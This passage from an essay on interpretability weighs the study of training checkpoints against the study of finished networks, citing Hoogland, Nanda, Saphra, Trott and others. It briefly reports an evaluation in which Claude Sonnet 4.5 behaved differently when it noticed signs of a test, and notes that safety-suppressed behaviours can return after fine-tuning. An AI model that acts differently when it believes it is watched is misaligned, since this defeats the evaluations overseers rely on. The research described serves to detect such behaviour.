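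Safety is another reason for this choice. A model changes gradually between phase changes, so people monitoring it have time to see where its behaviour is heading, but a phase change gives them little warning. The founders hoped to detect phase changes during training and so show evaluators when and where to look. In the best case, developers could prevent a dangerous capability from forming, or stop the training run.

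As other researchers began to study checkpoints, many used "developmental interpretability" for all such work. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term this way, for research that includes probing across training and following circuits as they change. Hoogland responded by separating the two. Interpretability over time means applying any interpretability method throughout training, which people did before his organisation existed and which needs no particular theory. Developmental interpretability, in his narrower sense, has three steps:

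1. Replace the actual training process with an idealised Bayesian learner, which is hard to run but easier to describe mathematically.
2. Use singular learning theory to predict how this learner would change and to design measurements, such as the local learning coefficient.
3. Apply the predictions and measurements to real training runs, and look for stages that nobody had noticed.

Barez and colleagues also treat developmental interpretability and what they call interpretability across time as separate research programmes, but distinguish them by purpose. They say the first aims to explain how abilities form, while the second aims to predict and control what a model will become. The patterning experiments, which used singular learning theory to change what small networks learned, count as developmental interpretability under Hoogland's definition but are closer to interpretability across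 time under Barez and colleagues' definition.

Hoogland has also given a practical reason for starting with development. The local learning coefficient is a single number for each checkpoint, so his group could learn much more from it by plotting it over training. Newer measurements such as susceptibilities give many numbers for one set of weights, so even the programme most closely associated with training history now relies on that history less for some purposes, though Hoogland says development remains central to the programme's aims.

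### The case for the finished network

Nanda co-authored the induction-head papers, so he knew first-hand what checkpoints could add. Asked on AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, how much interpretability is about training, he answered that "to a first order, it's entirely about looking at the final network". He described the core of the field as understanding a single checkpoint, even if that takes great effort.

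His main reason is that he wants people to be able to examine a particular advanced system and find out whether it is deceptive or otherwise unsafe, which he considers more important than answering general questions about how networks learn. In *200 COP in MI Analysing Training Dynamics*, part of a list of 200 concrete open problems, he writes that understanding training isn't necessary for understanding a fully trained system. He also worries that superficial insights into training could help companies build better models faster while leaving everyone just as confused about how the models work.

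Nanda recommends understanding the final model first, because networks already have more dimensions than anyone can easily handle and time adds another. He told AXRP that in the modular addition work, he tried hard to understand the network at the end of training, and the account of what happened earlier "just fell out".

Modular addition was a favourable case, however, because the network's waves had the same meaning at every checkpoint. In a language model, the features change during training, so tracing their history takes separate work.

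The finished network is enough to answer questions about how a deployed model behaves now. Barez and colleagues describe an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it noticed signs of a test. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness, suppressed that direction, and evaluated the model again to see how it would otherwise behave. They did not need to know when in training the awareness arose.

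Another argument is that a component's origin does not settle its present role. Many of the heads that matter for few-shot learning in finished models began as induction heads, so classifying them by their history would get their current function wrong. Interpretability researchers rely on this argument more often than they state it. Wang and colleagues described the heads in GPT-2 small, and Lindsey and colleagues described the features in Haiku, without first asking how they arose.

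Nanda allows one exception. Networks may contain "vestigial organs" that were useful early in training but that a later algorithm has replaced, and researchers might need checkpoints to understand them. In 2023 he knew of no concrete example but said he would be very surprised if there were none. The selective neurons in image classifiers now look like an example.

### What timing can and cannot show

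Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if a structure is responsible for some ability, the two should arise together, and that checkpoints therefore make causal claims more precise. But many things change at the same time during training, so seeing two of them arise together can mislead as easily as a correlation in a finished model. Olsson and colleagues raised this objection to their own evidence about the largest models.

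In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes a case in which two changes coincided during training, but the timing left much unexplained. He and a colleague studied how Pythia models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the models' representations of these words with people's judgements of how closely the meanings are related. The models began to separate the meanings at about step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. At the same point in training, two of the four attention heads in one layer of the smallest model (14 million parameters) began attending from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning.

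Trott points out that the timing did not show that the heads helped. He and his colleague ablated the heads at each checkpoint and compared the damage with the damage from removing random heads. Removing the heads did no harm early in training, before the model had the ability, but impaired the ability afterwards. The effect was partial, especially in larger models, where other heads could do the same work. The smaller models' heads also worked poorly when the researchers altered the sentences, which suggests that the heads did something simple, such as attending one word back. The timing had helped the researchers find heads that mattered, but they needed interventions and altered sentences to find out what the heads did.

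The timing of a change can also hide its cause. Barez and colleagues note that in controlled experiments, many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sudden improvement. A researcher who looked only for a head that changed as abruptly as the model's performance would have missed them.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) offers a way to sort out such disputes using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims. The hierarchy separates observing that two things go together, changing one to see what happens to the other, and asking what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Researchers often use words such as "circuit" and "mechanism" without saying which kind of claim they mean. Ablating a finished network's induction head supports a claim about what that network relies on now but,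 as Barez and colleagues observe, does not show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. To show that, researchers have to change training itself, as Olsson and colleagues did with smeared keys.

### Whether researchers lacked checkpoints

Interpretability research may have relied mostly on finished networks simply because outsiders had nothing else to study. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely include intermediate checkpoints, and that access to several training runs of a large model is even rarer. OpenAI's GPT-2 fits this explanation. The number of studies that have used Pythia since 2023 also supports it, because it suggests that researchers examine checkpoints when they can get them.

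Access to checkpoints does not fully explain which results used training history, because groups that trained their own networks did not always use them. Anthropic trained all of its models itself and could save checkpoints during training. It used them to study induction heads, but relied on finished models for its sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs.

Academic groups also did not study intermediate checkpoints, even when their networks were small enough that storage was no obstacle. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT themselves but compared only the finished network with an untrained one. Storing 200 checkpoints of Othello-GPT at four bytes per weight would take about 20 gigabytes. Adhikari trained tiny networks on 60 sequences and studied only the final networks.

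When Nanda advised researchers to start with the final model, he also listed collections of checkpoints they could use, including Stanford's GPT-2 models, Pythia, and about 200 checkpoints for each of his own toy models. So his preference does not come from a lack of access either.

We can only infer why laboratories left their checkpoints unused, and they may have done work that they did not publish. Biderman and colleagues suggest that anxieties about advanced AI and companies' production needs push mainstream interpretability towards explaining why a finished model gave a particular output. In many cases, the researchers may have needed only the final weights to answer their question.

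Outsiders still lack the access they would need to find out when an ability appeared in most frontier models. They also cannot easily use Saphra's other method, which is to train many models that differ only in random seed and see whether a structure and a behaviour vary together. This method needs no checkpoints, but it does need many complete training runs.

### What extra checkpoints cost

Saphra writes that repeating an analysis on a few intermediate checkpoints involves "very little overhead". That is true if the analysis takes little computation, such as running a probe or recording where a head attends, and the researcher already has the code and the checkpoints. Analyzing five checkpoints then takes about five times the computation of analyzing one.

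Studying checkpoints takes more compute when the method requires training a new tool on each one, as with the transcoders behind attribution graphs. At 210 GPU hours per checkpoint, training transcoders for five checkpoints of a small language model would take about 1,050 GPU hours. Reading the graph of a single prompt by hand at all 154 of Pythia's checkpoints would take one person nearly eight working weeks.

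But Saphra asks for several checkpoints, not 154. The expense is a good reason not to follow a whole graph through training, but a weaker reason for a well-funded laboratory not to look at even one earlier checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues turned to checkpoints because dictionaries and circuit searches had offered little insight into when a concept emerges, and they reduced the work by fitting one crosscoder to a few checkpoints at a time.

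### Where the two sides part

Most of the arguments on both sides are sound for one question and weak for another:

| Question | Most direct evidence | What the other side can add |
|---|---|---|
| What does this model do, and by what mechanism? | Interventions on the final weights | Checkpoints can expose leftovers and suggest where to look |
| Why did it come to work this way? | Checkpoints, and retraining under changed conditions | The finished mechanism shows what there is to explain |
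| What will it do after more training? | Predictions from earlier checkpoints, tested on later ones | Final weights may contain abilities that the model does not yet show |

Nanda cares most about what a particular model does, and Saphra describes her own work as asking why. Barez and colleagues also distinguish studying learning for its own sake from studying it to understand a model. Nanda's objections apply mainly to the first, and he agrees that a brief look at training can help a researcher decide what is relevant in the final model.

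*ExPLAIND* (2025) is closer to explaining learning. It presents a method that attributes a model's behaviour to its components, training examples and training steps together, though researchers usually study these separately. Applied to a transformer that grokked modular addition, the method revealed a previously unreported phase in which the input embeddings and final layers align around a representation the network had already learned.

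In a forked run, researchers restart training several times from the same checkpoint, change one thing, such as the order of the data, and compare the resulting models. Earlier work with this method found that forks from early checkpoints can end in different basins, while forks from later ones tend to end in connected solutions. Comparing forks shows roughly when the outcome was settled, which researchers cannot learn from one finished network. Saphra's classifier clusters raise this kind of question about when an outcome is settled.

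The case for using training history has the most practical importance, and the least evidence, when the goal is to predict what a model will do after more training. Developers and users often fine-tune finished models. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that safety training can suppress a behaviour without removing the underlying ability, so that later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks brings the behaviour back. Testing the model's current answers would not reveal this. Changing the original training data may have a more lasting effect than safety training. After researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, the models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material. That result came from training new models on different data and did not depend on intermediate checkpoints.

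Forecasting from checkpoints is still at an early stage. Biderman and colleagues report that partly trained copies of a model predict which passages it will memorise better than smaller finished models do, but they judged the method insufficient. Nanda had some success in predicting when a network would grok, but only with quantities he calculated from all the checkpoints, including those saved after grokking. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning has a similar weakness, because researchers study the completed mechanism first and then look for its beginnings. Nobody has yet shown that the local learning coefficient can predict a transition before it happens.
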